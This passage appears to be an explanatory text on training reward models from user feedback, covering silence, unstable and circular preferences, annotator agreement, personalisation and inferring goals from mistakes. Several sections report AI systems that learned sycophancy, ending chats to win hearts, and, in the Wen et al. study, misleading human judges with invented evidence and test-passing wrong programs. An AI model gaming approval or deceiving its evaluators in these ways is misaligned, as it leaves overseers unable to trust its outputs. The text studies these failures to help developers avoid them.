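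Users also give hearts to single replies, whereas reward models usually learn from pairs of replies to the same request. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one randomly chosen reply from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at ranking new pairs than one trained on full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This is encouraging for developers who have only thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. But annotators had judged every reply, so the test did not measure the effect of letting users choose when to react.

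Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and varied the weight on hearts. They tested each version on about a million live prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

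A 28% increase from a base of 0.1% is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot also became less helpful and began to end conversations for no reason. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. A meeting summariser with the same tendency might say a warm goodbye instead of asking which of two launch dates is right.

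Users may also reward behaviour that the developer doesn't want. The reward model for hearts sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised a model for breaking its safety rules.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified one of the contributing factors as an additional reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. This fits the Meta result, in which training on reactions mostly changed the chatbot's tone. Similarly, a summary that praises the reader's part in the meeting could earn a thumbs-up even if it leaves out a decision.

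### Who stays silent

Users ignore many errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found only 11 cases of user feedback in 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, in which annotators had marked 48 errors. Even if each case concerned a different error, users gave no feedback on 37 of the 48, or 77%. People seem to give more feedback to newer models, but silence is still weak evidence of acceptance.

Suppose our user considers 20% of summaries to be errors, objects to 23% of those, and never objects to an acceptable one. When the user says nothing, the chance that the summary was an error falls only from 20% to 16%. A developer who counted silence as acceptance would put the error rate below 5%. It is just as hard to interpret a user closing the window straight after reading a summary, since they may have found what they needed or given up.

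The ratio of praise to complaints is also a poor guide to the error rate. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 15 pieces of negative feedback for every positive one, and they point out that users have more practical reason to correct a model, which can get them a better answer, than to thank it.

Some people stay silent because of the feedback tool itself. Frik and colleagues, who worked with eBay, inspected 40 AI products and found that eight had no way to give feedback. Others hid the buttons until the user hovered over the output or pressed and held it. They also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Some doubted that anyone would read their comments. Some who had a serious problem to report didn't use the thumbs buttons because they thought these were only for voting. Participants also disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the output they had just seen or to the whole feature,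 so a thumbs-down under our user's summary might be a complaint about the summariser in general.

Frik and colleagues recommend placing clearly labelled thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the output, followed by a short optional list of faults and a comment box. Participants were more interested in specific options such as "Left out important info" than in "Not what I was looking for". Developers should choose the listed faults carefully, because users may under-report others. Participants were imagining problems in a paid interview, so the study shows what confuses people but not how many more would give feedback if the design were better.

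Passive measurements can provide some information about silent users. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowdworkers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. But the gaze data came from webcams, and many people would object to a meeting summariser that used a webcam to track their eyes as they read.

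Unreported errors mislead developers most when users report some kinds of error more readily than others. Suppose that over a year 100 summaries omit a decision and 20 give a wrong date. The user objects to 10% of the omissions, which are harder to notice, and to 60% of the wrong dates. The developer receives 10 complaints about omissions and 12 about dates, and concludes that dates are the bigger problem.

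To correct this, the developer can ask the user to check a random sample of the summaries that drew no reaction against the transcript. Suppose the developer estimates from the sample that, of all the summaries that drew no reaction, about 90 omitted a decision and 8 gave a wrong date. Adding the complaints then gives the true totals of 100 and 20. With many users, the developer also has to follow up with those who don't answer, or the sample will have the same bias as the complaints.

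## Checking whether judgements are stable and shared

A user who sees the same summaries twice may judge them differently the second time. Our user prefers A to B 82% of the time, so a developer who asks twice will get the same answer only about 70% of the time. In general, if *q* is the chance that the user picks the output they usually prefer:

**chance of the same answer twice = q² + (1 − q)²**

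The chance that a user gives the same answer when a comparison is repeated is lower when the outputs are close in quality. For outputs A and D, which are far apart in quality, it is 96%. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the user has no standard. But behavioural scientists have found that people sometimes answer without having an opinion, or form one in response to the question.

### Answers without an opinion

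Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) describes a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin. Converse thought that many people had never considered the issue before the interviewer raised it. Answers from such people are now called *non-attitudes*.

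Two different explanations fit this result. Perhaps 30% of people had firm opinions and the other 70% answered at random, which gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65%. Or perhaps everyone had an opinion and expressed it 77% of the time, which also gives 65%. A third interview wouldn't distinguish between them, because under both, 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. The difference matters to a developer, who should discard random answers but can average noisy ones.

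Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, attribute much of the instability in survey answers to randomness in how people decide. Across 53 surveys, they found that 23% of people changed their answer when asked an identical two-option question again, usually within minutes and apparently without noticing the repetition. Rewriting four questions to meet modern standards made no clear difference. If Jenke and King are right, a typical respondent expresses their usual preference about 87% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for that kind of noise.

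Jenke and King accept that everyone lacks opinions on some subjects. Our user surely cares whether a decision is missing, but may have no preference between "the team met" and "the team gathered". If the form requires a choice, the user will make one even without a preference, so the developer should offer "no preference" as an answer.

### Preferences formed while answering

In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed evidence that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. The best-known evidence is the *preference reversal*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated in 1971. They later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets like this one:

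- **Safe bet:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, otherwise lose 24.
- **Long shot:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, otherwise lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose each about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic argues that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize because both are amounts of money. When some prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money, these reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

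Economists tried to eliminate the effect with larger stakes and clearer instructions, but mostly failed. It did disappear in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. People reviewing summaries rarely work under such conditions.

The form of a question could affect our user in the same way. "How many minutes did this summary save you?" draws attention to length, while "Would you send this to the team?" draws attention to missing decisions. Neither answer is the user's "true" preference. If the model will decide which summaries go to the team, the developer should ask the second question.

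Preferences can also shift during a decision and then shift back. Simon (2008) found that such changes had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A user's answers may therefore be consistent within a session but differ from those they give a week later. Criteria drift can look the same during a session, but a lasting change should still be present when the user is asked again later.

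### When preferences go in a circle

Suppose a user prefers summary E to F, F to G, and G to E. No set of quality scores can represent this, because the three gaps always add up to zero and so can't all be positive:

**[r(E) − r(F)] + [r(F) − r(G)] + [r(G) − r(E)] = 0**

If the user makes each of these choices 80% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three summaries the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More data won't improve these predictions.

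A sensible user can end up in a circle by choosing whichever summary is better on more criteria:

| Summary | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Best | Middle | Worst |
| F | Middle | Worst | Best |
| G | Worst | Best | Middle |

E beats F on accuracy and completeness, F beats G on accuracy and brevity, and G beats E on completeness and brevity.

Noise also produces circles. With the example's scores, a user who compares A with B, B with C and C with A once each will produce a circle about 9% of the time. But if the Bradley–Terry model is right, the two directions are equally likely, because the score gaps around the circle sum to zero. If repeated comparisons keep producing circles in the same direction, that is evidence that one score per item isn't enough to describe the user's judgements.

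In a preference reversal, a gambler chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, which can look like a circular preference. Slovic describes a 1990 experiment in which only 10% of reversals came from circular preferences, and the rest came from the difference between choosing bets and pricing them. A developer whose ratings and comparisons conflict should therefore first check whether the way the questions were asked caused the conflict. Preferences that really are circular may not matter for detecting errors, since a user who ranks three summaries in a circle might accept all three.

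### Sorting unstable ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether people's answers reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They looked first at PRISM, whose participants rated AI replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person had rated an identical reply to an identical message at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases into four kinds:

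| Kind of response | Example and ratings | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
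| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't show how common they are among all ratings, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose only cases where the ratings differed. The sorting also depends on the researchers' view of which subjects people could care about. They put all 18 cases of small talk under non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one rating to another, but a slip of the mouse could also explain a change from 100 to 10.

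In their wider estimate for PRISM, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, but only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, people may have had good reasons to rate the replies differently.

The second test checked whether people rated reworded requests consistently. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system for harm, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests, including three pairs they considered equivalent. For those three, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers considered one request clearly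 worse, but people rated it at least 15 points less harmful than the other in 8% of cases.

There were only seven pairs, and one researcher decided which were equivalent. The results also varied by subject, with differences of more than 30 points in 24% of cases for the reactor requests but only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

### What happens without inconsistent annotators

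Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict. They split the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency wasn't just noise that averages out. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

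The appendix suggests a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only consistent annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and using only inconsistent ones flipped 11 verdicts. The published 18.6% matches the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150, so dropping the inconsistent annotators seems to have changed only 11% of verdicts. Li and colleagues had also deliberately included many borderline requests, whose verdicts flip more easily.

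The measure of inconsistency compares how widely a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how widely they vary across random sets of requests. It doesn't use repeated questions. Requests on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them may look less consistent than someone who rates them all as harmful. This could explain part of the 13-point gap.

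Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better model of noise would not resolve the inconsistencies. A non-attitude contains no information about the person's values, whereas a constructed preference contains some, so they think the two need different treatment. This is a good reason to investigate inconsistencies, but it is hard to tell the two apart from a single pair of ratings. The researchers also argue that carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and depended on wording and content. They found that age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance.

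Proponents of filtering or reweighting inconsistent answers argue that systematic errors don't average out, so they disagree with critics who say existing training works well enough. But they concede that nobody has shown that these methods produce a better reward model. Until someone does, a developer should treat inconsistency as a reason to look at the question again, not as grounds for deleting a user's answers.

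### Repeating questions to one user

A small repeat test takes little effort. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate of consistency. If our user gives the same verdict on 16 of 20 repeated items, the consistency rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%.

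The strength of a preference helps to show which answers will last. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

| First answer | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
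| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The researchers decided that the weak preferences were too unreliable and used only the strong ones to train and test their main model. With so few pairs, the gap between 59% and 74% could be chance. Even the overall figure is compatible with people having real preferences and expressing them noisily, since we would expect a repeat rate of 70% from our user on A and B. A developer with little data might keep the weak preferences but give them less weight, because discarding them removes the close calls, where preference data would help a model most.

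### How often people agree

When there are several users, the developer also needs to know whether they share a standard. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, which trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Later figures are similar. *Aya Model* (2024) reports average agreement of 67% across five languages, ranging from 57% for Serbian to 77% for Russian. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% on a sample of 300 prompts.

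Experts also disagree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 58% of pairs. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

Agreement can be much higher. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. A correlation isn't directly comparable with a percentage of matching choices, and a high correlation is easier to achieve when some responses are clearly much better than others.

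Percentages can also mislead when nearly all outputs are acceptable. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5% of summaries at random. They will agree on 90.5% of summaries without sharing any standard at all. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

For these reviewers, kappa is 0, but kappa can seem too low when nearly all the judgements are the same. In one check in *PairPref*, one annotator approved all 200 items and the other approved 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of items, yet kappa was still 0. The data contained too few rejections to show whether the annotators would agree about errors. A developer should include enough faulty summaries in the test and report both percentage agreement and kappa.

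The most useful benchmark for agreement between people is how often each person agrees with themselves. If two users have identical scores and the same amount of noise, they will agree with each other as often as each repeats their own answers. Agreement of 70% between them suggests different standards if each user repeats 95% of their own choices, but not if each repeats only 70%. The developer has to measure both rates on the same pairs, because both depend on how close the outputs are.

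### Noise, wording and standards

When people disagree with one another more often than they change their own answers, they may understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. The developer can ask people what they took the word to mean, or replace it with narrower questions. If two users agree that a summary omits who objected but disagree about whether it is "complete", they may differ only about whether a complete summary must say who objected.

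| Cause of disagreement | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | People change their own answers too | Collect more judgements and average them |
| Different readings of a word | Narrower questions reduce the disagreement | Reword the question |
| Different standards | People repeat their answers and still disagree after the wording is clear | Model the differences, or decide openly whose standard applies |

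People do have different standards. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate requests as more harmful, and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. But background and personality explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Fitting models to individuals' judgements improved predictions significantly. A developer should therefore learn a user's standard from that user's judgements rather than guess it from age or education.

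Spread in the ratings is weaker evidence that people's standards differ. *PEARL* (2026) reports that people's average ratings of each AI model in PRISM had a standard deviation of over 13 points. But PRISM participants asked their own questions, and some people give higher ratings to everything, so the spread reflects differences in the conversations and in how people use the scale as well as differences in standards.

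### What one average model hides

The simplest option is to pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what such a model learns when the data leave out *hidden context*, their term for missing information that affected people's choices, such as who made them.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American students on university applications. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose that including information about the grant lowers the quality of a response by 1 point for each well-off student and raises it by 10 for each low-income student. If 80% of the students are well off, including it raises average quality by 1.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour the response without it, so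 the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, a rule from the theory of voting:

**Borda count of an output = average share of people who prefer it to each of the others**

This ranking can depend on which other outputs are in the pool. Suppose five users rank three summaries, K, L and M. Three users put K first, L second and M third, and the other two put L first, M second and K third. K beats L by three to two, but averaged over both opponents, L wins 70% of its comparisons and K wins 60%, so the pooled model ranks L first. Without M, K would come first. The three users who like K could also put it first by falsely claiming to prefer M to L, which would cut L's average to 40%.

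Majority preferences can be cyclic even when no individual user's preferences are. If the columns for accuracy, completeness and brevity in the earlier table were the rankings of three users, two of the three would prefer E to F, two F to G, and two G to E.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled model ranks outputs by their true average quality if the differences between people resemble independent noise of the same kind for every output. That may be roughly true of small differences in taste, but it isn't true in the Pell Grant example because a few people care much more than the rest. No method can always recover the true average from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how much each person cares.

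### Predicting a range of scores

Instead of one score, Siththaranjan and colleagues' model can predict an average score μ and a spread σ for each output. The chance that a randomly chosen judgement favours y₁ over y₂ is then:

**P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )**

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Suppose the acceptability threshold is 0. A summary with an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5 is acceptable to about 98% of readers. One with an average of 1.5 and a spread of 2.0 scores higher on average, but 23% of readers would reject it.

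A test of this idea used Anthropic's comparisons, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model's input didn't show which standard applied to each comparison. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that the data mix different standards.

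Using the spread also made the model less likely to favour harmful replies. On prompts designed to trick an AI into giving a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A version that predicted a range of scores for each reply and judged it by the bottom 1% of that range did so 13% of the time. Accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

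The developer has to record who made each judgement, because a wide range doesn't show who would reject a summary or whether the variation comes from noise, wording or different standards.

### A model for each person

Fitting a separate reward model to each person avoids averaging across people but needs a lot of data. *EXACT* (2026) tried this with ten PRISM users who had made about 20 comparisons each. With three base models, the personal models predicted choices with 55%, 59% and 50% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

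A better approach is to borrow from other people. In its simplest form, the estimate for a user is a weighted average of what their own judgements suggest and what the group's suggest:

**personal estimate = (n · own + k · group) / (n + k)**

Here *n* is the number of judgements the user has made, and *k* is the number of judgements the group's estimate counts as. *k* should be small if people differ a lot and large if individual judgements are noisy. Suppose the group takes 0.5 points off for a missing decision, the estimate from our user's choices alone is 1.5, and *k* is 20. The combined estimate is about 0.8 after 10 judgements and about 1.3 after 100.

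Reward models use other people's data in more elaborate ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes models that learn a few dimensions of preference from everyone and only the weights on those dimensions from each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a shared starting model that adjusts quickly to a new user, and tests it on Reddit summaries with 50 comparisons per new person. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) gives a shared model a written description of the person's preferences.

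A few judgements may be enough to help. *P-GenRM* (2026) measured accuracy on Chatbot Arena users with different numbers of comparisons per person:

| Comparisons per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Drawing on groups of similar users raised accuracy with three comparisons to 74.3%, and raised accuracy on PRISM from 65.3% to 67.5%. Three comparisons might show that a user likes short answers, but they can't cover wrong dates, missing decisions and everything else our user cares about. The levelling off at four comparisons may mean only that the model had learned the easy preferences.

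Much of the other evidence comes from simulated people, who may be easier to predict than real users. Tang and colleagues used 100 training comparisons for each of 50 famous people, with GPT-4 guessing what each person would prefer. PersonalLLM, another common test, builds each artificial user as a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which suits methods that assume people's preferences are weighted mixtures.

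### When to leave personalisation out

People don't always want an answer that makes use of what a system knows about them. In the ChatGPT study, each pair contained one answer written with the participant's personal information and one written without it. The instructions for using the information varied:

| Instruction to the AI system | Preferred personal answer | Preferred other answer | About the same |
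|---|---|---|---|
| Use it only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use it where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use it whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers had picked pairs in which the information made a large difference, so the results may not apply to everyday questions. They also tested personalised answers, not personalised reward models. Still, the results show that a system with more information about a user can give that user worse answers. Automatic judges did not detect this, and chose the personalised answer much more often than the participants did.

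Even an accurate personal model may be hard to use. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trained simulated robots to suit scripted users and found that some users' reward models were much harder to learn from than others. Starting from behaviour already trained for another user helped, especially for users for whom ordinary training had worked poorly. Nobody has shown that the same happens with language models and real people.

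Some criteria, such as correct dates, shouldn't vary between users. If a model of one user's criteria accepts wrong dates, that user probably just didn't check them. A developer can apply the same factual criteria to all users and let the weights on length, layout and minor omissions vary. A new user starts with the group's weights, and the developer changes them only when this improves predictions of judgements the user made on a different day.

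## Telling a user's standards from a user's mistakes

Suppose our user approves 60% of the summaries that give a wrong date. Perhaps they mind wrong dates only 40% of the time, because the date hardly matters in many meetings. Or perhaps they always mind, but notice only 40% of the wrong dates. The approvals are correct in the first case, but in the second they are all mistakes by the user's own standard, and a model trained on them will learn to let wrong dates through.

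If the user rejects a summary only when they notice the wrong date and also mind it, then:

**chance of rejection = chance of noticing × chance of minding, once noticed**

Both explanations predict that the user flags wrong dates at a rate of 0.4, as does a user who notices 80% of wrong dates and minds half of those. Another thousand verdicts would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but wouldn't separate how often the user notices wrong dates from how often they mind the ones they notice. Checking whether the user's answers are stable doesn't help either, because someone who skims can miss the same date twice and appear consistent.

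The developer can separate noticing from minding by marking the wrong date, putting the relevant line of the transcript beside it, and asking again. The user now notices the error nearly every time, so if they reject 16 of 20 marked summaries, the chance that they mind it is about 80%. The chance that they noticed it when it was unmarked must then have been about 50%, though with only 20 answers it could be anywhere from 43% to 69%.

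Marking a fault may also make it seem more important. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of people checked AI answers for a list of errors and then rated them overall, while another group gave only an overall rating. The first group's ratings tracked the listed errors more closely. They may have noticed more errors, or the list may have made those errors matter more to them. A developer can check for this second effect by marking some harmless details too. A user who rejects those as well is probably reacting to the marking.

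### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner* *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and blind spots. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, a pair explains the person's behaviour when:

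**p(R) = π**

Every reward function passes this test with some planner, such as one that ignores *R* and outputs π. Further experiments can't help, because we already assume the observer knows π completely.

The obvious response is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly any longer than that. Here they are for our user, below the sensible explanation:

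| What the user wants | How the user chooses | What a system serving these wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dates and complete summaries | Sensibly, but misses some faults | Get every date right |
| To give exactly the verdicts they do give | Perfectly | Preserve the verdicts, including the missed dates |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything at all |
| To avoid giving the verdicts they do give | As badly as possible | Reverse every verdict |

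Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is longer than the other three because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This part of their argument is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's view can change over time.

Another part of the argument is firmer. If we reverse both halves of the sensible pair, the user wants wrong dates and is bad at getting them. The behaviour is the same, and the program is only a couple of minus signs longer. So we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

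Marking the date doesn't solve this on its own, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer also knows how the user reacts to marked dates. Someone could still insist that the unmarked verdict shows the real standard and that marking makes the user fussy. We reject this because we assume that people judge better with the relevant facts in front of them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative* and argue that it can't come from observation alone. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share many such assumptions.

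Assumptions about how someone reached a decision can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, and she stays in even though her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. If she wants money, she has worked out that her cards are probably better. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. She takes the same action for either of these opposite goals, but knowing her reasoning would let us tell which one she has. Our developer can collect some similar evidence by recording whether the user opened the transcript before approving.

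One reply to the theorem is that program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. Another objection is that the argument proves too much, since it also seems to show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions. One can accept the parallel and conclude that physicists rely on more than simplicity too.

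A third reply is that nobody needs the split, because a good model of behaviour predicts what people will do without it. The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* answers that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, which is a different task from prediction. This seems right for our purposes. A developer can ignore the theorem when predicting whether the user will press "accept", but not when trying to catch errors the user misses.

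Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons of video clips, makes a similar point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He thinks that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, we wouldn't know how to extract a reasonable account of what that person wants. Making a model of the person more accurate only makes it a better imitation. A perfect model of our user would approve 60% of summaries with wrong dates. To do better, the developer needs a model of the user's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

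He also thinks the problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. Wrong dates fit this description, because the transcript shows the correct date and inattention explains the slip. A user who approves a summary that leaves out a colleague's objection is much harder to interpret. They may have missed the omission, decided that the objection didn't matter, or never thought about whether minutes should record objections.

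### When the model of choice is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that users' mistakes are random and scatter evenly around the true score. But a fault missed through inattention always makes a summary look better than it is, so these errors don't average out.

Let *n* be the chance that the user notices a fault, *m* the summary's margin above the acceptability threshold when they do, and m′ the margin it would have without the fault. Then:

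**P(accept) = n · σ(m) + (1 − n) · σ(m′)**

Summary C is the same as A apart from the wrong date, so *m* is −1.5 and m′ is 1.0. If the user notices 40% of wrong dates, they accept C 51% of the time. A developer who assumes that the user notices every error will infer a margin of about 0.05 and conclude that C is barely acceptable. The wrong date then appears to lower the margin by 0.95 points instead of 2.5. More verdicts make the developer more confident in the wrong number. To correct it, the developer needs a separate estimate of *n*, for example from marked summaries.

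The damage a wrong model does depends on how wrong it is. If the user notices 95% of wrong dates, the estimated margin is −1.3, which is close enough. The estimate becomes positive, and C begins to look acceptable, when the user notices fewer than about 42% of them.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how far real behaviour can depart from each standard model of human choice before the inferred reward becomes faulty. They start from the view that all these models, including the one used here, are wrong to some degree. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) raises the practical concern that a small error in the model of behaviour might cause a disproportionately large error in the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which the assumption of random mistakes failed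 because people kept making the same mistake.

### How often people miss errors

Hosking and colleagues measured how tone affects the errors people find. They told language models to answer cautiously, normally or assertively, and had crowdworkers mark factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error:

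| Tone of the answer | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels aren't neutral, but the gap is large.

The same project shows how the ambiguity can distort a list of criteria. When Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered people's overall ratings, refusing to answer had the largest effect and factual errors had little. The table suggests that people often didn't notice the factual errors, so a developer who concluded that they care little about facts could be wrong.

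A system trained on approval can make its errors harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program. The judges earned more for being right, so when they approved a wrong output, it was almost certainly a mistake and not a matter of taste.

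| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

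These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2024, and more time would surely have helped the judges. But the result means that a user's chance of noticing an error can change. If the summariser trains on the user's approvals, it may come to make the kinds of errors that this user misses, and our developer's estimate of *n* from last month will be too high.

People who know the subject, or the purpose of the test, can still misjudge answers. In the last round of *Plausibility as Failure*, researchers asked chatbots about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, then listed changes that might have been in it. None of the three evaluators reported this, although all three belonged to the research team. They also tended to treat many references as a sign of quality, and confused correctness with depth.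 Three evaluators are too few to show how common these mistakes are, but their results suggest that people asked to score "correctness" separately won't always do so.

Work from 2026 finds the same problem:

- *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smaller errors and 55% of the largest.
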